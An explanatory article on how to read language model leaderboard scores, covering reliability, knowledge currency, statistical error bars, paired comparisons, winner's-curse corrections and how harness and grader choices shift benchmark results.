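# Language model leaderboards and reliability: how to read the scores, test knowledge of changing facts and measure usefulness in practice

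## What a leaderboard score says and what a user needs to know

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write answers to requests in ordinary language. Companies and research groups keep releasing new models. Leaderboards are public rankings of these models, based either on their scores on a benchmark (a set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers) or on the votes of users who compare their answers. Developers quote these rankings when they launch a model, and many readers take a high rank as a sign that they can rely on the model.

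How much a leaderboard score tells a user depends on the work the model will do. Suppose the staff of a public advice service answer questions about benefits, housing and tax, and the service wants a model to handle the simpler ones. A leaderboard shows Model A at 88% and Model B at 86%. The manager needs to know whether the model they choose will give correct, current answers every day. Neither score is enough to establish that, partly because of how such scores are produced.

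### How a score becomes a rank

A benchmark consists of items, each a single question or task. Most items come with a reference answer, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. To run the test somebody also needs a harness, meaning the prompts, settings, code and grader through which the model is tested. In the simplest case the grader gives each item a 1 or a 0, and the score is the average:

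score = items marked correct ÷ all items

In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model writes a short answer and the grader checks whether it exactly matches the reference answer. MMLU, another standard test, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*). Many leaderboard operators average each model's scores across several benchmarks and rank the models by the result.

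The same answers can produce different scores under different graders. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that comes close to the invented service's problem, with 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public rules and services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model earns credit only if it picks exactly the right set, so finding two of three correct options scores zero. This rule is sensible where a half-right answer about eligibility could mislead somebody, but a more lenient grader would have produced higher percentages.

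Averaging hides things too. On the same test Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on questions about local government than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher. And a plain average gives every item the same weight, which callers to an advice service do not. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the leaderboard's 88% and 86% come from equal numbers of items on three topics, and that most of the service's questions concern benefits:

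| Topic (invented figures) | Model A | Model B | Share of the service's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 96% | 86% | 15% |
| Housing | 94% | 86% | 15% |
| Benefits | 74% | 86% | 70% |
| Plain average | 88% | 86% | |
| Average weighted by the service's questions | 80.3% | 86% | |

Model A leads on the leaderboard and would do clearly worse in the service. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, puts the point formally, using the vocabulary of software engineering. Every user has an operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands they actually make. In the simplest case the chance of failure on the next demand is

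failure probability = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the user makes demand x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Two people with the same program can therefore meet very different failure rates. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that came into play, on average, about once in 5,000 years. In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that strikes every five years prevents 0.2. Benchmark designers often pick hard questions in order to expose weaknesses. That is a good way to find faults and a poor way to learn how often callers will run into them.

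Leaderboards built on votes do not use reference answers. On Arena (formerly LMArena), the best known of them, a user types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the user votes for the better reply. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. The ratings reflect which replies people preferred, and a voter who does not know this year's benefit threshold cannot tell that a fluent answer giving last year's is wrong.

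### What leaderboards do well

Leaderboards are still useful, mainly because they give every model the same test. The Open LLM Leaderboard, an early example, tested every model on the same questions in the same order. Without a shared test, a buyer would be comparing each model's score on whichever test its developer preferred.

They also let people other than the developer check its claims by running the test. Sayed and Schuldt describe one medical leaderboard that lists only models which remain accessible, so that its operators can validate the submitted results. Stanford researchers run the evaluations for another leaderboard themselves. This check is weaker than it could be, because only four of 24 leading language model benchmarks supplied scripts for reproducing the results, according to an analysis cited in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025).

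Running a benchmark costs less and takes less time than a trial with real users, and reading somebody else's results costs even less. The invented service could not try forty models on its callers, but it could use leaderboards to narrow the forty to five. Experts seem to use leaderboards in much the same way. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports on eight computer science researchers who doubted that leaderboards were trustworthy but still used them as rough aids to decisions. The sample is small, but their habit is defensible. Sayed and Schuldt also favour leaderboards as one step in choosing a model, but say they cannot be the only step.

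### Four things that one number seems to show

When the manager asks whether the model will give correct, current answers every day, the manager is treating several properties as one, and leaderboard readers tend to do the same.

**Capability** is whether a model can do a task at all. This is what a benchmark score comes closest to measuring, provided that the items require the ability in question. The degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure is called its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats construct validity as what gives a benchmark its value. It was missing in a case described by Eriksson and colleagues, where an image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays was spotting the chest drains that doctors had already inserted to treat them. A benchmark for the advice service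 would have the same defect if a model could find the right answer by picking the longest option every time.

**Reliability** is how dependably a model gives acceptable results across repeated runs, rewordings and ordinary faults. A benchmark usually puts each question in one wording, but callers to an advice service will ask whether they qualify for help with rent in many different ways. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions without changing their meaning and counted how many each model got right in every version. Four models within 2.8 points of each other on GSM8K differed by up to 11.1 points on this stricter count. Among 164 pairs of models with accuracies within 3 points of each other, the more accurate model had the smaller share of always-right questions in 40. Many of these models were small, so the gaps may not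 carry over to the strongest systems, but Model A's two-point lead is within the range where these reversals occurred. Researchers measure success at least once in k attempts (pass@k) separately from success every time (pass^k), and an advice service needs something much closer to the second.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in models' capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. Its reliability measures deliberately exclude accuracy, so an agent that fails the same task every time counts as perfectly consistent on it. Newer agents may therefore fail less often than older ones, even though their behaviour has become only a little more consistent, robust and predictable.

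**Currency** is whether a model knows the current facts. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If the invented service's model has a cutoff in January and the rent rules change in April, it will have learned the old rules. A closed-book test, one without web search or supplied documents, shows what the model can answer from training alone. For example, the manager could switch search off and ask for this month's benefit rates.

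Some wrong answers come from outdated knowledge. In a July 2026 run of *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against current Australian clinical policy, ten models answering from recall gave 571 wrong answers. Of the 153 that the researchers could classify, 66% gave a rule that a newer one had replaced, 22% gave a foreign rule and 12% gave a value found in no rule. The other 418 were unclassified, so the true share of outdated answers could be well above or below two-thirds. A model that accurately recalls a repealed rule needs a different remedy from one that invents rules.

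Web search is the obvious remedy, but it helps only if the model uses it. All ten models that Liu and colleagues tested could search, but Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 13.5% of the questions, while DeepSeek V3.2 searched on 99.8%.

Benchmarks can also go out of date. A static benchmark keeps the same questions and reference answers after release. One example is CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers that Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) generated from the British government's website. Their paper, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, warns that the current version will become outdated as policy changes. A model with up-to-date knowledge can then lose marks for correct answers.

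**Practical effectiveness** is how much using a model improves the outcome of real work, compared with not using it. Leaderboards lack this comparison. In the CIVI study, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78% of the questions correctly, while five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150. On those figures, replacing careful staff with that model would make the answers worse. But an adviser with a queue of callers does not have unlimited time, and the study did not test a person and a model working together.

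Tests of the British government's own chatbot show why users need several separate measurements. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy and an answer rate of 88% for questions within the chatbot's scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79 in every 100 in-scope questions received an accurate answer. The team also surveyed app users, of whom 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The survey analysis for the app pilot drew on 45 responses, so those percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people. Users also said the chatbot saved them time, but the published findings don't compare them with people who looked up the same information without it.

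An overall accuracy figure does not hold for every topic either, so users cannot assume it applies to their own question. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), asked the chatbot a small set of common tax questions and found signs that its accuracy was below 90%. When asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot answered that no capital gains tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, and tax may well be due. LITRG acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than the government's.

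A leaderboard needs predictive validity to justify reading it as a forecast of any of this. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores or ranks on a test forecast results elsewhere, especially in use. If the invented service tried five models for six months and each had a lower error rate than the models ranked below it, the leaderboard would have shown some predictive validity for that service. Researchers have seldom made this comparison. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which attempts it for tests of common sense, describes the relationship between academic scores and usefulness in later tasks as still relatively unexplored.

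### How wide the known problems range

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. More than half dated from 2023 or later. They sort the complaints into nine groups. Some concern the material itself, such as careless labels or questions that have leaked into training data. Others concern the people involved. For example, a company that sells a model has little reason to publicise a test on which the model does badly. Still others arise over time, as when models improve until nearly all of them score close to 100% and the benchmark can no longer be used to tell them apart.

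The review is better evidence of how varied these problems are than of how common they are. Its researchers started from well-cited critical papers, followed citations from there, and by default left out papers that introduce new benchmarks, so a benchmark that works well had little chance of appearing. They do not call for abandoning benchmarks, but they judge them unfit to be the main source of assurance on their own, and they ask for standard methods of deciding which ones to trust. *AI benchmarking* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's plain-language summary of the work, lists what a trustworthy benchmark would need, including good documentation, clearly defined tasks and metrics, and regular updates.

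A benchmark's popularity is a poor substitute for those checks. Eriksson and colleagues point out that researchers often introduce a benchmark alongside a new model, and that if the model becomes popular, the benchmark can also become a standard, whether or not it suits the purposes people later use it for.

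## Deciding whether one model's lead is larger than chance

Even a carefully documented benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally good questions would have given every model a slightly different score. One model's lead over another might therefore disappear if the questions changed.

### How far a score moves by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions, most of which nobody has written. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. When each item scores 1 or 0,

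standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of items the model got right and n is the number of items. Suppose the advice service writes its own test of 500 questions and Model A gets 395 right (these figures, like all the service's figures below, are invented). The score is 79.0%, and the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side captures the pool score about 95% of the time. Here it runs from 75.4% to 82.6%.

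On tests with fewer than a few hundred items, the usual formula tends to give error bars that are much too small, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They recommend other methods, some of them Bayesian.

The allowance for chance also depends on what the reader wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, points out in *New Report*, its summary of the work, that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without it being clear which has the higher generalized accuracy. The advice service needs generalized accuracy because callers will ask their own questions, not the benchmark's.

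### Comparing two models on the same items

Model B gets 387 of the 500 questions right, or 77.4%, so Model A leads by 1.6 points. If the two models had sat different tests, the standard error of the lead would combine both models' errors, √(1.8² + 1.9²), and come to about 2.6 points. But they answered the same questions. If the set happened to be easy, it was easy for both, and that part of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains comes from the items on which the two models' results differ:

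| Invented results, 500 items | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 367 | 28 | 395 |
| A wrong | 20 | 85 | 105 |
| Total | 387 | 113 | 500 |

A paired comparison gives each item +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the lead, 8 ÷ 500 or 1.6 points. Its standard error is

√( ((28 + 20) ÷ 500 − 0.016²) ÷ 500 ) ≈ 1.4 points

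The 95% interval for the lead therefore runs from about −1.1 to +4.3 points. It includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each of the 48 items that only one of them got right would be like a coin toss, and 48 tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 20 about three times in ten. Model A could still be four points better, but the benchmark has too few items to show it.

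Miller calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it needs no extra questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain on 40 comparisons from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The paired method needed fewer questions than the unpaired formula in every comparison, by a median factor of 2.15.

Pairing requires item-by-item results, but many leaderboards show only totals. For that case, Wang (2025) offers a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The rule is that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a lead is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, the invented leaderboard with Model A at 88% and Model B at 86% would need roughly 1,000 items for the two-point gap to reach the 95% standard.

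Many gaps on real leaderboards fall short of Kotawala's standard, which is stricter than 1.96 and counts a gap as resolved only if it is at least 2.8 standard errors wide. If the true gap were 2.8 standard errors, a test of the same size would detect it 80% of the time. Of the 40 comparisons among five fairly small open models, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of two points or less. Every gap above five points was resolved. Even on a benchmark as large as MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 items, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved.

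Error bars that developers obtain by running the same test several times measure only what Wang calls prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently on each run. They don't include data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs are still useful because averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a paired comparison can typically detect a lead of 8 points with one answer per question, and 2 to 4 points with averaging.

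### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent, but often they are related. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error on DROP was about three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent. When Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's questions by subject, the number of neighbouring pairs of models that could not be reliably separated rose from four to six of nine.

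Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found much the same with 15 models on MMLU. They tested every pair of models, corrected for the number of comparisons, and counted how many rivals were demonstrably better or worse than each model, which gave each one a range of possible ranks. When they counted each combination of question and prompt wording as a separate observation, the ranks looked settled. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The second analysis is the appropriate one for a buyer whose subject is not among the 57.

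### Why the top score is usually too high

A paired test suits two models that the reader picked before seeing the scores, but leaderboard readers usually look at whichever model came first. Every score depends on both ability and luck, and the model with the highest of many scores was probably lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the winning bidder was often the one who had most overestimated the oil.

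In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulate two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. Across 3,000 tests of 500 tasks each, the winner scored 51.5% on average, although the winners' true success rate averaged only 50.3%. The weaker model won 43% of the time.

The winner's curse is worst when many models of similar ability compete, as they do near the top of most leaderboards. Keeping the questions secret does not remove it. A developer who tests several private versions of a model and submits the best one adds another round of selection before the leaderboard ranks the models.

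### Estimating the winner's luck

If researchers could draw hundreds of new benchmarks from the same pool of questions, they could see how far each winner's score exceeded that model's true ability. Xu and colleagues approximate this using a single benchmark. Their resulting report, called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), relies mainly on the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by repeatedly drawing m tasks from the benchmark's N, where m is smaller than N.

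Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a since-retired test of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories. The score is the share of issues that a model, working with its agent software, resolves. Their snapshot from February 2026 has 173 entries, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, returning each task to the pool after drawing it, so that some appear more than once. Keep all 173 results for each drawn task, so that every model faces the same tasks. (The number 268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.)
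2. Rank the models again on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the model that now comes first, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. For this purpose the full score stands in for the model's true ability, so the excess is the winner's luck.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
5. Multiply the average by √(268 ÷ 500), about 0.73, because a test of 268 tasks is noisier than a test of 500. Subtract the result from the published top score.

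In general, for the model in position k,

adjustment(k) = √(m ÷ N) × average over draws of (score on the draw − score on all N tasks)

where both scores belong to whichever model ranks kth in that draw. The adjustment is therefore attached to a position on the leaderboard and says nothing about a particular model's luck.

Small gaps between similar models are partly luck. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500 tasks each time, treats those gaps as more real than they are, so the original leader wins too many draws and the estimated excess in its score is too small. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks adds noise, so closely matched models change places more often, as they would on a new benchmark, while a large gap usually holds. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated benchmarks where they knew each model's true ability. The winner's raw score was too high by 1.41 points on average.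 The ordinary bootstrap reduced that error to 0.46 points, and the smaller draws reduced it to 0.21.

The same draws show how secure each rank is. A model's estimated probability of holding a given rank is the share of draws in which it finishes there. Leaving out the 10% of draws with its best ranks and the 10% with its worst gives the model an 80% rank interval. To form tiers, the method goes down the leaderboard and adds each model to the current tier if all the tier's intervals, including the new model's, have at least one rank in common. Otherwise, the model starts a new tier.

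### What the correction does to real leaderboards

Two entries tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%. The procedure subtracts 1.12 points for first place, but because of the tie, Xu and colleagues average the adjustments for first and second place. This lowers both scores by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this correction.

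The ranking is less certain than the score. The two leaders had a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of coming first, and the third-placed entry had a 26.4% chance. Both leaders' rank intervals ran from 1 to 6, and 13 entries shared the top tier.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. On 12, more than one model shared the top tier. Six of the 14 show the range:

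| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
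| WildBench v2, chat requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The two tests with only 50 tasks have the two largest adjustments. The telecom test is also small, but its leader is far enough ahead to be the only model in the top tier.

The top tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 models with 80% intervals but 29 with 99% intervals. The intervals also describe rankings on draws of 268 tasks, which vary more than rankings on 500 would, so a paired test on all 500 tasks might separate two models that share a tier. A tier is best read as a shortlist of models that this benchmark gives little reason to choose between.

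### How far to trust the correction

Nobody knows the true abilities of the models on a real leaderboard, so Xu and colleagues checked the method by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the same models on the other half, which played no part in choosing the winner. Over 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the winner's average error was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it.

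The correction did worse than those averages on some tests. It left 3.2 points of a 7.8-point error on LiveBench's instruction-following test and overshot by 1.6 points on the airline test. Individual scores also remain imprecise, because the method removes the upward bias but not the random noise. In the simulations, the winner's typical error (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points.

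Anyone who owns a test can also use the split in a simpler way. The advice service could choose a model on one set of questions and then score only that model on another. The winner's curse doesn't inflate the second score, although that score still has a standard error.

The proof behind the method assumes that tasks are independent draws from one pool and that models fall into tiers, with exactly equal ability inside each tier and a clear gap between tiers. Xu and colleagues describe the exact ties as a deliberate simplification for models that are very close in ability. The correction works less well the further a leaderboard departs from this simplification. In a simulation with two models ten points apart, the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the method still subtracted about 0.18.

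Tasks in SWE-bench Verified are probably not independent, because many come from the same repository. When Xu and colleagues let each repository's tasks vary together, the first-place adjustment rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. Some of that shrinkage may have another cause, because the repository version also dropped the smaller draws, which alone would narrow the rank intervals. The estimate of the winner's inflation therefore seems more reliable than the list of entries in the top tier.

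Methods that resample existing results cannot detect some errors. A model's score will be too high in every resample if the model saw the questions in training or if its developer published only favourable results. These methods treat each model's recorded answers as fixed, so they miss the variation between runs. They also cannot show whether fixing software issues is relevant to the buyer's work.

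### How many tasks a test needs

The answer depends on the smallest difference worth acting on. Neuhof and Benjamini include this in their tests as an indifference margin and suggest setting it in advance, based on knowledge of the field. If the gap between two models is smaller than the margin, the user would treat them as equivalent. For the advice service, a one-point lead might not justify a model that costs twice as much.

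To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d between two models at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs about

n = 7.84 × v ÷ d²

where v is the variance of the item-by-item differences and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². In the invented comparison v is 0.0957 and d is 0.016, so the service would need about 2,900 questions to settle a lead of 1.6 points. It has 500. In an example of Miller's, with a three-point gap and somewhat more variable differences, the answer is 969, and Miller advises that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

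Keeping the winner's curse small requires a separate calculation. Xu and colleagues give the rule

N ≳ (δ ÷ ε)²

where ε is the largest average inflation the designer will accept and δ measures how strongly selection favours the winner among closely matched models. Their estimate of δ for SWE-bench Verified is about 25.1, with inflation in percentage points. Holding the inflation to one point would take about 630 tasks, and half a point about 2,500. To reach a tenth of a point, the benchmark would need some 63,000. These are planning figures, since they assume the same models and the same kind of task, along with the exact ties.

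Both rules count independent questions, so a designer also has to decide how many sources to draw the questions from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of this choice on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. If the advice service wrote its 500 questions from 25 pages of official guidance, perhaps far fewer than 500 would be independent. Using more pages and taking fewer questions from each would make the test more precise without making it longer.

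## Checking how much the score depends on the test setup

Adding independent questions makes a score more precise, but two careful teams can still publish different scores for the same model on the same questions. This is because a benchmark fixes the questions and reference answers but usually leaves much of the harness to whoever runs the test.

### What a benchmark leaves open

On a multiple-choice test, the tester decides how to word the instructions, how to label the options and in what order to show them. The tester also decides how to read the answer. One method lets the model write a reply and searches the text for a letter or digit. The other method needs no reply. The software takes each option in turn, works out how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. A common version of the calculation is

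option score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the option, and each p is the probability the model gives to one token after everything before it. Dividing by T stops long options from losing merely because they are long.

Many current models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. In the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as the setting was raised. On two coding tests, more effort always made the model write more but raised its score much less consistently. Reasoning can also improve only part of a model's performance on a task. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on 40 industrial maintenance tasks in which switching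 reasoning on raised a model's marks for clarity from 61% to 92% but did not change its marks for retrieving data. A leaderboard score obtained at maximum effort may therefore come from a slower and more expensive setup than the one a buyer plans to use.

An agent's score depends partly on the software that gives it tools, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, with standard agent software and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In *AutoLab* (2026), a test of long research and engineering tasks, Kimi K2.6 scored an average of 0.21 with one agent program and 0.64 with another that let it recover from mistakes by trial and error.

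The typical effect is smaller than in those cases. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares models and agent software across many benchmarks, adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark. The best and worst models differed by 0.451, and the best and worst agent software by 0.087, about a fifth as much. But the models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide gap is unsurprising. A difference of nearly nine points from the software could easily decide which of two neighbouring models on a leaderboard ranks higher.

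### The fragility grid

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on multiple-choice tests, with the result of every question in every setup. Twelve open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks. Each model was tested in 26 setups, which Parupudi calls a fragility grid. In 24 of them, which combine four prompt formats with six option orders, the software reads the model's written answer. In the other two, it compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. All 26 resemble setups that evaluators already use. The models always wrote their most probable answer, so random variation between runs did not affect the results.

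Gemma 4 31B scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. Even Mixtral 8x7B, whose scores varied least, had a range of 18.5 points. Of the questions a model answered correctly in the reference configuration (letter labels, original order, written answer), it got an average of 85% wrong in at least one other configuration.

An item is robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise. No model answered more than 21.5% of the items correctly in every configuration. Gemma 4 31B led the reference ranking with 88%, but it answered only 3.7% of the items correctly in every configuration.

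Four models came first in at least one configuration, and Parupudi concludes that choosing a harness means choosing a winner. The leads show how far that holds:

| Setup | Configurations | First place | Winning score | Lead, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in brackets | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 | 81–82% | 187–240 |
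| Digits | 6 | Qwen3 14B in all 6 | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Longer instruction, with letters | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in 4, Qwen3 14B in 2 | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| Option probabilities | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B in 1, Mixtral 8x7B in 1 | 60–61% | 1 and 3 |

The last row is effectively a tie, as Parupudi acknowledges, and Mixtral's win disappears when TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks, is left out. Gemma and Qwen won 24 configurations between them, Gemma by a median of 181.5 items and Qwen by a median of 98.5. But the six leads in the longer-instruction format were too small to meet the 95% standard, given a standard error of about 26 items by Wang's rule of thumb. That leaves 18 clear wins, 12 for Gemma with letters and six for Qwen with digits. The results support a narrower version of the claim, that on these questions the choice between letters and digits decided whether Gemma or Qwen won.

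### Where the spread comes from

The two probability-scored configurations probably explain Gemma 4 31B's score of 31%. Parupudi attributes the lowest score of any model, 28% for Gemma 4 12B, to this kind of scoring. These configurations also change the task. The software tries each of the four options separately as a continuation of the question, so the model never sees them together, even when the question begins "Which of the following".

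Most of the spread remains after dropping both configurations. With digit labels in one of the option orders, the second-place model scored 52%, so Gemma 4 31B scored no more than that. Its best score with letters was 89%, a gap of at least 36 points between two setups that both use written answers.

A drop that large from relabelling the options is a reason to suspect the software that reads the answers. In the grid, models could write only eight tokens, and the software marked an answer wrong if it found no letter or digit in the expected form. A model that opened with a polite sentence could reach the limit before naming its choice. The software also converted replies to capitals before looking for a letter, so it could mistake the word "a" for option A. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work. Until someone does this, the grid's results depend on both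 what the models know and how well they follow a strict answer format.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that reading errors matter. The researchers put questions to seven models in 12 wordings and scored the results in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, an older Gemma model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings when software compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Among four open models, the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models always finish in the same order.

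On a mathematics test, rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as steady as the model grader's. Even when people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result across all 12 wordings, so some of the variation comes from the models' answers rather than the grading.

### Whether neighbouring models are really tied

Parupudi makes a stronger claim about the models' ranking, concluding that "the order is not in the data". The evidence is that all 11 pairs of neighbours in the reference ranking are tied on the items that are robust for both models in the pair. Five pairs have identical results, four differ on a single item, and in the other two the differences cancel out.

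But the filter makes ties likely however much the models differ in ability. A jointly robust item separates two models only if one is right in all 26 configurations and the other is wrong in all 26. A model that does not know the answer will seldom be wrong every time. If it guessed at random each time, the chance would be 0.75²⁶, or about 1 in 1,800. If it always picked the first option, it would be right at least once, because the six orders put each of the four options first at least once. The filter therefore usually removes items that either model does not know. For each pair, only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 items remain, mostly questions that both models answer correctly or both get wrong.

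One objection is that fragile items may simply be hard. Parupudi replies that items a model consistently gets wrong stay in the comparison. That is true, but a model that guesses on a hard question will rarely get it wrong every time.

The method counts the bottom pair, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.2 3B, as tied, even though Mixtral scored 8.2 points higher in the reference configuration and Llama did not outscore it in any of the 26 configurations. An order that holds in every configuration is good evidence of a real difference on these questions. Counting how often each order reverses is more useful, and Parupudi also reports those counts. Qwen3 32B lost to Qwen3 4B in one configuration, while Gemma 4 12B, which led Qwen3 14B by a tenth of a point in the reference ranking, lost to it in 21.

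All these results come from fairly small open models that answered four-option questions without written reasoning. The effects may differ in size for the strongest systems or for written advice.

### When another model does the grading

Written advice has no multiple-choice letter for software to check, so testers often use another language model to grade it. The grader reads the question and the answer, usually with a reference answer or a marking guide, and returns a verdict. Some graders instead compare two answers and pick the better one. Changing only the grader can change the score in both cases.

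Testers often defend a grader by citing how often it agrees with people. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

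In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model graders on about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot replies, graders that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance agreement does not seem to explain the whole drop, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. On JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875, while Llama 3.3 70B, which had ranked fifth on MT-Bench, scored only 0.283. A grader therefore needs checking on the kind of question it will grade.

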